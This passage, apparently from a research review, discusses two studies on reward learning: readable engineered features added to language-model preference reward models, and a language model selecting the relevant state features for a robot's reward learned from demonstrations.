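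There is less evidence about the full combination, in which a language model proposes the features and human choices set their weights. Two studies test parts of it. One, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), adds readable, engineered features to language-model reward models that predict which response people prefer. In its ablation, adding all the features raised the area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking quality on which guessing scores 0.5) from 0.74 to 0.84, and no single feature came close to that gain. The result supports using named features alongside a learned reward, but people, not a language model, designed the features.

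In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learns a neural reward from demonstrations paired with instructions, and a language model identifies which parts of the robot's state matter for an instruction. Simulated people had preferences over five features, including the distance from a laptop and the orientation of a mug. Giving the network the instruction as an extra input wasn't enough, because the network easily overfitted to accidental correlations. The language model helps by ruling out irrelevant inputs, which is simpler than inventing a feature such as shade.
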